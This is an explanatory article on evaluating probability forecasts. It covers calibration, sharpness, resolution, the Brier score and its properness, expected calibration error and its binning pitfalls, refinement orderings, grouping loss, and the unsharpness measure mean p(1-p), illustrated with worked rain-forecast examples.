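# Calibration, sharpness and unsharpness in probability forecasts

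## What are calibration and sharpness?

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely an event is, such as a 0.3 chance of rain tomorrow or a 0.02 chance that a borrower defaults. A single forecast is nearly impossible to fault, because a 0.3 chance of rain is consistent with both rain and no rain. Statisticians therefore judge many forecasts together, and two of the properties they look for are calibration and sharpness. Calibration is how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 0.3 forecast. Sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1, whatever the outcomes. Forecasts can be calibrated without being sharp. For example, if it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 0.5 every day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more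 likely to be rainy.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Let p be the forecast probability of rain and y the outcome, with y = 1 if it rained and y = 0 if it did not. An invented forecaster covers 100 days and uses only three values of p.

| Forecast p | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

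It rained on 33 of the 100 days, so the base rate, the overall share of cases in which the event happens, is 0.33. On the forecaster's 0.1 days it rained exactly as often as she said, on her 0.4 days more often, and on her 0.8 days less often. A plot of the fourth column against the first is called a calibration curve, or a reliability diagram in weather forecasting. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Her curve is on the diagonal at 0.1, above it at 0.4 and below it at 0.8.

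Calibration also has a looser meaning. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, counts predictions as calibrated on a set of events when the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. By this definition, the invented forecaster is perfectly calibrated over the 100 days as a whole, since 50 × 0.1 + 30 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.8 = 33 and it rained 33 times. Her errors at 0.4 and 0.8 cancel. The usual definition is stricter and requires a match at each level of p. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, called the match of overall averages calibration-in-the-large and the match at each level calibration-in-the-small. Under either definition, as Höltgen stresses, calibrated predictions indicate how many events will occur but not which ones. That is enough for a gambler who collects the same payout on every winning bet, but less useful to someone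 planning a wedding on a particular day.

Machine-learning researchers usually boil the calibration curve down to a single number, the expected calibration error or ECE. It averages the gaps in the last column, each weighted by its share of the days:

0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.06.

So the forecasts differ from the observed frequencies by six percentage points on average. A computer model seldom issues only three round numbers. It will output 0.137 one day and 0.142 the next, and no exact value recurs often enough to check. The analyst therefore sorts the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events there. In symbols, ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|, where n_b of the N forecasts fall into bin b, p̄_b is their average and ȳ_b is the share of events among them. The ECE depends a good deal on the choice of bins.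 If all 100 days go into one bin, the average forecast and the share of wet days are both 0.33, so the ECE is zero even though the forecasts are the same.

### The Brier score and why it rewards honesty

ECE measures only calibration. The standard score for the forecasts as a whole comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed averaging the squared difference between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. The invented forecaster's squared errors add up to 4.5 on the 0.1 days, 7.8 on the 0.4 days and 5.0 on the 0.8 days. The total is 17.3, which gives a Brier score of 0.173. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores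 1, and one who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The natural comparison for the forecaster's score of 0.173 is the score from forecasting the base rate every day. Someone who said 0.33 on each of the 100 days would have scored 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221, so the forecaster did a fair amount better. Brier made the same comparison with ten real rain forecasts. He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the modern score. On today's scale the ten forecasts scored 0.095, while a constant forecast of 0.3, the share of those ten occasions on which it rained, would have scored 0.21.

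Comparing Brier scores without a baseline can make the less skilled forecaster look better. Yates imagined two doctors diagnosing a disease, one with a Brier score of 0.13 and the other with 0.23. The first looks better, but only 10% of her patients had the disease, so a constant forecast of 0.10 would have scored 0.09 and beaten her. The second doctor's patients had it 45% of the time, so a constant forecast of 0.45 would have scored about 0.25, slightly worse than he did.

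Brier worried that forecasters under evaluation may state whatever they think will score well instead of what they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) call this hedging and define it as stating a probability p that differs from the probability q one really holds. They date the idea of a "proper" score, one that makes hedging pointless, at least as far back as work by Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

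That the Brier score is proper takes three lines of algebra. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and states p. By her own lights it rains with probability q, costing (1 − p)², and stays dry with probability 1 − q, costing p². Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term, q(1 − q), does not involve p, so nothing she says can change it. The first is never negative and vanishes only when p = q. Her best move is to say what she believes. With q = 0.7, honesty costs her 0.21 in expectation. Shading the forecast down to 0.5 or puffing it up to 0.9 costs 0.25 either way, and claiming certainty costs 0.30. (The leftover term, computed from the stated forecasts and averaged over them, is their unsharpness.)

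Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the absolute error |p − y|, which is the Brier score without the square. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she is honest and only 0.30 if she says 1, so she can lower her expected penalty by exaggerating. Brier wrote that under his score, a forecaster who tries to win with unjustified zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". The best-known other proper scoring rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty but don't make beliefs accurate, so a forecaster who sincerely believes that it rains every Tuesday will state that belief and score badly.

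### Sharpness belongs to the forecasts, resolution to the match

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the distinction in the form that statisticians now repeat: calibration is a joint property of the predictions and the events, and sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. Measuring calibration therefore requires both the forecasts and the outcomes, but anyone can compute the sharpness of next week's forecasts today, or increase it by exaggerating them.

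Syrjänen (2025) complains in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* that there is less agreement on how to measure sharpness than on how to check calibration. When the forecast is a whole distribution over tomorrow's temperature, analysts use the width of prediction intervals, the variance or the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are), and these can rank the same forecasts differently. Usage varies even in the simpler case of yes-or-no events, where each forecast is a single probability. The heavy-rain study *Radar Maxima* (2025) defines sharpness as the variability of the forecasts, so a forecaster in a desert who says 0.01 every day has no sharpness. If sharpness is instead measured by closeness to 0 or 1, the same forecaster is extremely sharp.

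Resolution is the property most often mistaken for sharpness. It asks whether the cases that received different forecasts turned out differently. The usual measure takes each group of days that shared a forecast, squares the distance between that group's share of rain and the base rate, and averages the result over all days. For the invented forecaster:

0.5 × (0.10 − 0.33)² + 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.33)² + 0.2 × (0.65 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.056.

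The stated probabilities affect this sum only by sorting the days into groups. Suppose the forecaster keeps her three groups but says 0 instead of 0.1, 0.2 instead of 0.4 and 1 instead of 0.8. Her forecasts are now much sharper, but her resolution is still 0.056 because each group contains the same days. Her Brier score worsens from 0.173 to 0.222 because she has overstated what she knew, and it is now slightly worse than the score of someone who says 0.33 every day.

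A forecaster can also get everything backwards. If she states 1 − p instead of p each time, the days she used to mark 0.1 are now marked 0.9. Every forecast is as far from one half as before, so sharpness is unchanged, and so is resolution. Her ECE rises to 0.52 and her Brier score to 0.529, but a listener who knew about her habit could recover the original forecasts by subtracting each one from 1. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) uses a forecaster who always has the right information but reverses its sign to show that resolution measures the information in forecasts and calibration measures freedom from systematic mistakes. The weather verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, likewise notes that a forecast system can be wrong and still have resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another.

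Forecasts can be sharp without having any resolution. Suppose a forecaster flips a coin each morning and announces rain with probability 1 or 0 accordingly. No forecasts are sharper, but over a long run it will rain no more often on the days marked 1 than on the days marked 0. Sharpness and resolution match only when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Each stated p then equals the observed share in its group, so resolution can be calculated from the forecasts alone.

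Forecasters tend to find calibration easier than resolution. Yates reproduced the record of a Chicago weather forecaster who predicted rain twelve hours ahead. The forecaster's calibration curve was much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution. Perfect resolution would require each group of days with the same forecast probability to be all wet or all dry, which no one should expect when forecasting rain that far ahead.

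### From Bross to the 2007 rule

In the 1950 paper that introduced the Brier score, Brier compared forecast and observed frequencies. He warned that good calibration does not show how useful the forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster used each category. He thought the most useful forecasts generally fall into the extreme categories.

Machete (2011), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, traces the word "sharpness" to a 1953 book by the statistician Irwin Bross, who paired it with "validity", his term for calibration. In 1963 the meteorologist Frederick Sanders related the two terms to how forecasters think. He described a forecaster as first sorting occasions into groups by how likely the event seems, then assigning each group a probability. He linked sharpness to the first step and validity to the second, and showed that the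 Brier score is the sum of a measure of each.

Sanders calculated his measure of sorting from the observed frequencies in each group, so in today's vocabulary it tracks resolution, not sharpness. According to Yates, Sanders called that term "resolution" and defined it so that lower was better. Ten years later Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, used the same name for the quantity computed above, for which higher is better. Readers of the older literature have to check which quantity an author means.

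The modern rule dates from 2007, when Gneiting and colleagues began their case for it with a simulation. They were working with quantities such as temperature and wind speed, for which a forecast is a whole distribution. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation drew a number from a bell curve whose centre moved from round to round. One forecaster knew the centre and issued the right curve. Another ignored it and issued the same wide curve every time. Two more issued curves that distorted the right one in different ways. The accepted check for calibration at the time did not distinguish the four. Their 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten, contained it between 89.5% and 90.7% of the time. But the fully informed forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide on average, while those of the forecaster who ignored the centre were 4.65.

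Their remedy was to "maximise sharpness subject to calibration", which means choosing the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. If sharpness came first, the rule would favour the coin-flipper. They tried it on 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the Oregon–Washington border, comparing three statistical methods. The method that did best on the calibration checks switched between weather regimes and used readings from nearby towers. It also had the narrowest intervals, averaging 5.31 metres per second at the 90% level, against 6.55 for a standard time-series model and 7.51 for a method that simply carried the latest reading forward. The choice was easy here because one method did best on both calibration and sharpness. The rule is harder to apply when no forecast is perfectly calibrated, which is one source of later disputes over it.

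The rule is now used well beyond meteorology. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) apply it to large pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. They explain that a calibrated forecast can be uninformative if it lacks sharpness, and that a sharp forecast is not trustworthy if it lacks calibration.

### Two other things called sharpness

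Some machine-learning papers use "sharpness" for a quantity that depends on outcomes. *Parity Calibration* (2023) and *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) define it as the average over bins of the squared share of events, Σ (n_b/N) × ȳ_b². Subtracting the square of the base rate gives resolution as defined above. For the 100 days of rain forecasts, this is 0.1645 − 0.1089, the same 0.056. In these papers, calling one method "sharper" than another on the same data therefore means that it separates events from non-events better.

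The other usage is from deep learning, where sharpness often means the curvature of the training loss, the error that a neural network's training is meant to reduce. A network is in a sharp minimum if small changes to its weights greatly increase that error, and in a flat one if they barely affect it. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method named after this sense, steers a network towards flat regions of the loss. This kind of sharpness is unrelated to forecasts, so a network in a flat minimum may give forecasts near 0 and 1 or near one half.

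## How can a forecast be perfectly calibrated and still say little?

Calibration is a condition on groups of cases, and the forecaster picks the groups. The days on which she gives a 0.3 chance of rain need not have anything else in common. She can group muggy days with clear ones and still be calibrated, as long as she states the group's average chance of rain.

The extreme case is the base-rate forecaster, who puts every day into one group. It rained on 33 of the 100 invented days, and she gives a 0.33 chance of rain for each of them. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless" once the listener knows the base rate.

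### Merging groups keeps calibration

A forecaster can also say little in less extreme ways. Suppose the invented forecaster corrects her three labels to match what happened, so that she says 0.1 on 50 days, 0.5 on 30 and 0.65 on 20. She is now perfectly calibrated, and she stays so if she merges any of these groups and states the average for the merged group.

| Forecasts used | Days with each | ECE | Brier score |
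|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.65 | 50, 30, 20 | 0 | 0.166 |
| 0.1, 0.56 | 50, 50 | 0 | 0.168 |
| 0.26, 0.5 | 70, 30 | 0 | 0.209 |
| 0.33 | 100 | 0 | 0.221 |

Merging the 0.5 days with the 0.65 days loses little information because their probabilities are close, but merging the 0.1 days with the 0.65 days loses a lot. The ECE is zero in every row, so it doesn't reflect either loss.

This holds for any calibrated forecast. Let S be the forecast and Y the outcome, and write E[Y | S] for the share of events among cases with forecast S, so that calibration means E[Y | S] = S. Let M be the merged forecast, which is the average of S over each merged group. Anyone who knows S also knows M, so the law of iterated expectations applies. By that law, averaging Y over a large group in one step gives the same answer as averaging within its subgroups first and then across them:

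E[Y | M] = E[ E[Y | S] | M ] = E[S | M] = M.

The first equality is the law itself. The second holds because S is calibrated, and the third because M is the average of S. So M is calibrated too.

Calibration doesn't depend on why the forecaster merged the groups or whether the grouping makes sense. If she sorts the days by weekday and states the true long-run share of rain for each, she is calibrated. Since rain doesn't depend on the weekday, all seven of her forecasts will equal the base rate.

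Merging groups of cases can be worthwhile when data are scarce. To correct a model's probabilities from past cases, an analyst estimates how often the event occurs in each group, or bin, and larger groups give steadier estimates. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) shows that using fewer bins makes the corrected forecasts better calibrated but worse at separating the cases. The best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so it about doubles when there are eight times as many cases.

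### Foster and Hart's two forecasters

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. After any even number of days both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second a Brier score of 1/4.

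Foster and Hart explain the difference by splitting forecasting into two jobs, sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Calibration depends only on whether the labels are correct. The 50% forecaster has labelled her single bin correctly, but half the days in it are wet and half are dry.

They also mention a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. She is miscalibrated, because the event happens on every odd day and never on an even day. But she separates the two kinds of day perfectly, and her Brier score is 1/16, a quarter of the 50% forecaster's. A listener who has studied her record can replace 75% with 100% and 25% with 0% and have perfect forecasts. A listener can't do this with the forecaster who always says 50%, because replacing 50% only gives another constant.

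A forecaster's knowledge of the weather shows in how they sort days into bins. Suppose rain nearly always comes in spells of exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can put the days after a first wet day in one bin and the days after a second wet day in another. If the pattern holds 90% of the time, the mean squared error within each bin is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain.

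### Calibration without any knowledge

A forecaster can even become calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose any sequence of wet and dry days. They prove that a forecaster who may randomise can still bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies.

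The forecaster has to randomise. Suppose that Nature hears the forecast first and makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecast of 40% is followed by rain and a forecast of 60% by a dry day, so the forecaster is off by at least 50 percentage points every time. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule does just as badly even if Nature moves at the same moment, because Nature can work out what she will say. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, illustrates the remedy with a forecaster who announces 30% or 60% with equal chance, while Nature has to choose without knowing which.

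One simple procedure uses only the forecaster's record of past forecasts and outcomes, with no other information about the weather. She finds two neighbouring forecasts, say 0.4 and 0.5, such that it has rained too often on her 0.4 days and too seldom on her 0.5 days. She then picks between them at random, with odds that depend on how bad each record is. Rain makes the 0.4 record worse if she picked 0.4, and the 0.5 record better if she picked 0.5. A dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, the expected worsening and improvement nearly cancel, so the errors grow more slowly than the number of days.

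A long calibrated record is poor evidence of expertise. A good Brier score is harder to fake. Foster and Hart point out that if each day has an independent 50% chance of rain, nobody can get a Brier score below about 1/4 in the long run.

A forecaster who knows something about the weather would stop using that knowledge if she switched to such a procedure. Foster and Hart show that she can become better calibrated while still using it. Whenever she has a number in mind, she instead states the share of wet days among all earlier days on which she had that number in mind. If it has rained on 40% of the days she would have called 70%, she says 40%. This does not change how she sorts the days, and in the long run it lowers her Brier score by at least the amount that miscalibration had added to it. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating".

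### Ranking calibrated forecasters by refinement

DeGroot and Fienberg proposed refinement as a way to choose between two calibrated forecasters. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could use only A's forecasts and random numbers to generate calibrated forecasts that use each probability as often as B does. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, compares this to passing A's forecasts through a noisy channel. Merging groups is the special case that needs no random numbers.

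The base-rate forecaster is at the bottom of the ordering, and a forecaster who says only 0 or 1 and is always right is at the top. Roughly, the more refined forecaster spreads her probabilities further towards 0 and 1. DeGroot cared about the ordering because a listener who can hear only one of two forecasters will prefer the more refined one, whatever decision he faces.

Many pairs of forecasters can't be ranked this way. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 0 on 25 days, all of them dry, and 2/3 on the other 75, of which 50 are wet. Forecaster B says 1 on 25 days, all of them wet, and 1/3 on the other 75, of which 25 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 1/6, but neither is more refined than the other. A roofer who needs a day certain to be dry should listen to A, because B never goes below 1/3. A race organiser who will cancel only if rain is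 certain should listen to B.

Every proper score ranks calibrated forecasters in an order consistent with refinement, but when neither of two forecasters refines the other, their ranking can depend on the score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) constructs two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking under the Brier score does not hold under another proper score. By contrast, any procedure that drives the calibration loss to zero under the Brier score also does so under every bounded proper score. Foster and Hart also show that a person who acts on calibrated forecasts has no regret, meaning that no consistent policy of responding differently to each forecast value would have served them better. This is also true of a person who acts on the base-rate forecaster's forecasts, even though they do no better than if they had looked up the base rate themselves.

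The ordering is now usually named after the statistician David Blackwell, whose work from the early 1950s DeGroot and Fienberg built on. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that the ordering applies only to perfectly calibrated predictors and does not measure how much more informative one is than another.

Refinement also compares forecasters one at a time, and their forecasts may be far more informative together. In an example of DeGroot's, two calibrated experts each put the chance of rain at either 1/4 or 3/4 every day. Over 16 days, they both say 1/4 once and both say 3/4 nine times. They disagree on the other six days, with each expert giving the higher forecast on three of them. It rains on exactly the ten days when they agree. Each expert is calibrated, since it rains on one of her four 1/4 days and on nine of her twelve 3/4 days. Someone who hears both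 forecasts knows for certain whether it will rain.

### The information a model throws away

One can often ask what a computer model could have forecast from its inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, start by observing that a model reduces many features of a case to a single score and may lose information in doing so. They call the resulting penalty the grouping term, after "grouping loss" in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015).

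Their example has two equally common kinds of case. The event happens in 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. A model that gives every case a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of all cases are events. Let Q be the probability of the event given everything the model has as input, here 0.9 or 0.1, and let C be the share of events among cases with the same score, here 0.5. The grouping term under the Brier score is the average of (C − Q)²:

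0.5 × (0.5 − 0.9)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16.

The model's Brier score of 0.25 consists of a grouping term of 0.16 and the 0.09 that remains even for a model that says 0.9 and 0.1. Miscalibration contributes nothing. The grouping term explains how calibrated forecasts can be vague. It is zero only if the forecast keeps all the information in the inputs about the outcome.

Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, can't reduce the grouping term. It replaces each score with another number, so two cases with the same score before recalibration still have the same score afterward. Separating them requires changing the model itself.

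The grouping term counts only information that is in the model's inputs but missing from its forecasts. If nobody had recorded which kind each case was, the 0.5 model would make the same forecasts, but its grouping term would be zero and its whole Brier score of 0.25 would count as irreducible. A calibrated model may therefore be vague because it fails to use evidence or because it has none to use, and its calibration curve looks the same in both cases.

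A calibrated model can give the same probability to people with very different risks. In an example from *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022), a model gives a group of patients a 0.6 risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But half the group might be patients who all have cancer, and the other half patients of whom only 20% do. The error from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities is called grouping loss. Nobody can observe each patient's true probability, so the authors estimate a lower bound on this loss. They take cases with the same score, split them into regions by their inputs, and compare the share of events in each region. If the cases scored 0.7 divide into one region with a share of 0.6 and another with 0.8, the model has missed at least that difference. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, notably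 when the test data differed from the training data.

Base-rate forecasting also comes up in research on the confidence of language models. *JUCAL* (2026) describes an "absurd" modification that replaces a classifier's top probability on every case with its overall accuracy. This reduces the ECE to zero without changing the accuracy, but the probabilities no longer show which answers are doubtful. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the same point about a model that states its average accuracy for every question. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which evaluates 41 models, warns that a very inaccurate model can get a low ECE by being consistently unconfident.

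*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and harder questions get fewer right answers. A method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. A method that bases confidence only on the question's difficulty has an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.17. Its AUROC, the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, is 0.83, compared with 0.50 for guessing. But it gives all ten answers to a question the same confidence, so it can't help a user choose among them.

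### Three things called "conservative"

People call forecasts conservative for at least three reasons, and only two of them involve miscalibration.

Some writers call forecasts "conservative" when they are calibrated but uninformative. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026), for example, describes a model with broad but calibrated intervals as statistically reliable but possibly "operationally conservative".

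Others mean that the forecasts are underconfident, with outcomes more predictable than the stated probabilities imply. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) defines this for yes-or-no events. A forecast of 0.7 is underconfident if the event happens more than 70% of the time when that forecast is given. A forecast of 0.3 favours the event not happening, so it is underconfident if the event happens less than 30% of the time. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), language models were underconfident on the easiest version of one task, where an answer only had to be within 20 years of the correct one. They stated 80.5% confidence on average and were right 92.0% of the time.

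The third meaning is deliberately erring on the safe side. DeGroot and Fienberg observe that a forecaster can give a high probability of rain on a dry day or a low one on a wet day, and that there is little reason to think she wants to maximise her score. If her listeners complain more about getting soaked than about carrying umbrellas, she may overstate the chance of rain.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two kinds of case. Suppose these are muggy days, when it rains 90% of the time, and clear days, when it rains 10% of the time, and that there are equally many of each.

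| Forecaster | Muggy days | Clear days | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uninformative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Underconfident | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Errs on the safe side | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.11 |

The uninformative forecaster has a perfect ECE and the worst Brier score. Someone choosing among the last three by ECE alone would pick her. The forecaster who errs on the safe side is overconfident on muggy days and underconfident on clear ones, because she shifts her forecasts towards rain rather than towards one half. She could avoid the miscalibration by stating 0.9 and 0.1 and advising people to take an umbrella whenever the chance is above 5%. Her caution would then affect only the decision, and each listener could set his own threshold.

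A perfectly calibrated model can be uninformative, but it can't be underconfident. A model is underconfident at a forecast of 0.7 if the event happens more than 70% of the time at that forecast, and calibration requires exactly 70%. The same holds at every other value. Berta and colleagues prove a more general version. Their calibration error is the sum of two nonnegative parts, one for overconfidence and one for underconfidence, so both are zero when the total is zero.

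The uninformative forecaster is not underconfident by the usual definition, which compares a stated probability only with the cases that received it. Although her 0.5 looks too timid on muggy days, when the evidence supports 0.9, she also says 0.5 on clear days, when it supports 0.1, and it rains on exactly half the days she says 0.5. Her fault is in the grouping term, because she gives the same forecast to days with different chances of rain. Recalibration would turn the underconfident forecaster's 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.9 and 0.1, but it would leave the uninformative forecaster at 0.5.

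### What a low ECE can hide

That argument requires perfect calibration at every stated probability, which results tables almost never report. They report a binned ECE, which can be zero even when the model is underconfident on every forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts 0.47 half the time and 0.53 the other half. The event happens 20% of the time after a forecast of 0.47 and 80% of the time after a forecast of 0.53, so both forecasts are underconfident by 27 percentage points. With the commonly used 15 equal-width bins, both fall into the middle bin, which runs from 0.467 to 0.533. The average forecast in that bin is 0.5 and the event happens half the time, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.233, and replacing the forecasts with 0.2 and 0.8 would lower it to 0.16.

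Underconfident forecasts can also cancel against overconfident ones in the same bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that the binned error never exceeds the true calibration error. For any choice of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a recalibrated image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

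Small samples tend to make the ECE too high, because even a perfectly calibrated model will show gaps in its bins by chance, and the ECE counts those gaps as error. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on data with a known calibration error. For yes-or-no events, most of the estimators that fit and measure on the same cases came out too high in 69% to 98% of trials. The true error behind an ECE of 0.02 may therefore be smaller, because of noise, or larger, because some errors cancelled out.

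Even an accurate ECE has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, which many users would consider worse. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes low confidences as misleading but less dangerous than false high ones. The simplest check is to compare average confidence with overall accuracy. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) did this for a released model whose documentation had suggested overconfidence, and found underconfidence instead, with an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767. The ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 bins because every bin erred in the same direction. In that case, the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy, whatever the bins.

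## What does the mean of p(1−p) measure?

A calibrated forecaster can be vague, and her ECE will not show it. A simple way to put a number on vagueness is to take each forecast p, multiply it by 1 − p, and average the results over all N forecasts:

U = (1/N) Σ p(1 − p).

This is unsharpness. A forecast of 0 or 1 adds nothing to it and a forecast of 0.5 adds 0.25, so U runs from 0, when every forecast is certain, to 0.25, when every forecast is one half. The invented rain forecaster said 0.1 on 50 days, 0.4 on 30 and 0.8 on 20, which gives

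U = 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.149.

She could have worked this out before the first of the 100 days, because no outcome enters the sum.

| Forecast p | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.01 or 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |

The value of p(1 − p) falls slowly as p moves away from 0.5 and quickly as p nears 0 or 1. Moving a forecast from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers its contribution by 0.01, and moving it from 0.1 to 0 lowers it by 0.09. This is because p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so U is 0.25 minus the average squared distance of the forecasts from one half. Different sets of forecasts can have the same U. A forecaster who says 0.2 every day has a U of 0.16, and so does one who says 0.5 on 64% of days and 0 on the rest.

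### The variance of a yes-or-no event

Suppose it rains with probability p, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The average value of y is p. Since y is always 0 or 1, y² equals y, so its average is also p. The variance of y is the average of y² minus the square of the average of y, which is p − p², or p(1 − p). U, the mean of p(1 − p), is therefore the average variance of the outcomes if the forecast probabilities are correct.

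For independent events the variances add up, so N × U is the variance of the total number of events. The rain forecaster's probabilities sum to 33 wet days, with a variance of 14.9 and a standard deviation of 3.9 days. Someone who says 0.33 every day also expects 33 wet days, but with a variance of 22.1 and a standard deviation of 4.7. The sharper forecasts narrow down the total as well as the individual days. (Real weather tends to come in spells, which makes the total more variable than this. U takes no account of that.)

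### The Brier score that a forecaster expects

A forecaster who states the probability p that she believes expects a squared error of p(1 − p), the term left over in the proof that the Brier score is proper. U is the average of p(1 − p) over her forecasts, so it is the Brier score she should expect if her probabilities are right.

A post in the journal of the forecasting website Metaculus calls the mean of p(1−p) the "subjective expected score". In the post, King Odysseus is deciding whether to consult the oracle of Delphi, who boasts a Brier score of 0.085. He can't judge that score without knowing how hard the oracle's questions were. An ideal forecaster would score about 0.085 on questions that all had a true chance of 9.4% or 90.6%, so he concludes that the oracle has been answering fairly easy ones.

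For the same reason, even a perfect model rarely gets a Brier score near zero. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) defines a perfect prediction as one that equals the patient's true risk. If a patient has a 20% risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, the perfect prediction is 0.2 and its expected squared error is 0.16. Hoessly advises treating an observed Brier score of exactly 0 as a likely sign of an error in the model or the numbers.

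A perfect model's expected Brier score depends on how the risks are distributed, even if the base rate stays the same. Hoessly compares three populations in which half of the people have the event on average. If everyone's risk is 50%, perfect predictions have an expected score of 0.25. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is one sixth. If half the people have a risk of 0 and the other half a risk of 1, it is 0. Each score equals the U of the perfect predictions. A model that is off by up to 0.1 in either direction has an expected score of 0.17 in the second population, which is better than the perfect model's 0.25 in the first.

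### What the spread of the forecasts takes away

U can also be split into a part that depends on the average forecast and a part that depends on how much the forecasts vary. Write p̄ for the average forecast. The average of p(1 − p) is p̄ minus the average of p², and the average of p² is p̄² plus the variance of the forecasts. So

U = p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p).

The first term is what U would be if the forecaster gave her average forecast every time. Varying her forecasts lowers U by their variance. For the rain forecaster, p̄ = 0.33 and the variance is 0.0721, so U = 0.2211 − 0.0721 = 0.149, as before.

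The manual page for Stata's *brier* command gives a local pundit's probabilities of winning for 20 basketball games. His forecasts ranged from 0.15 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.4785 and a variance of 0.0438, so his U is 0.4785 × (1 − 0.4785) − 0.0438 = 0.206. The manual describes the forecast variance as how much discrimination the forecaster is attempting. The pundit's actual Brier score was 0.183, somewhat better than his forecasts implied, though with 20 games the difference could easily be luck.

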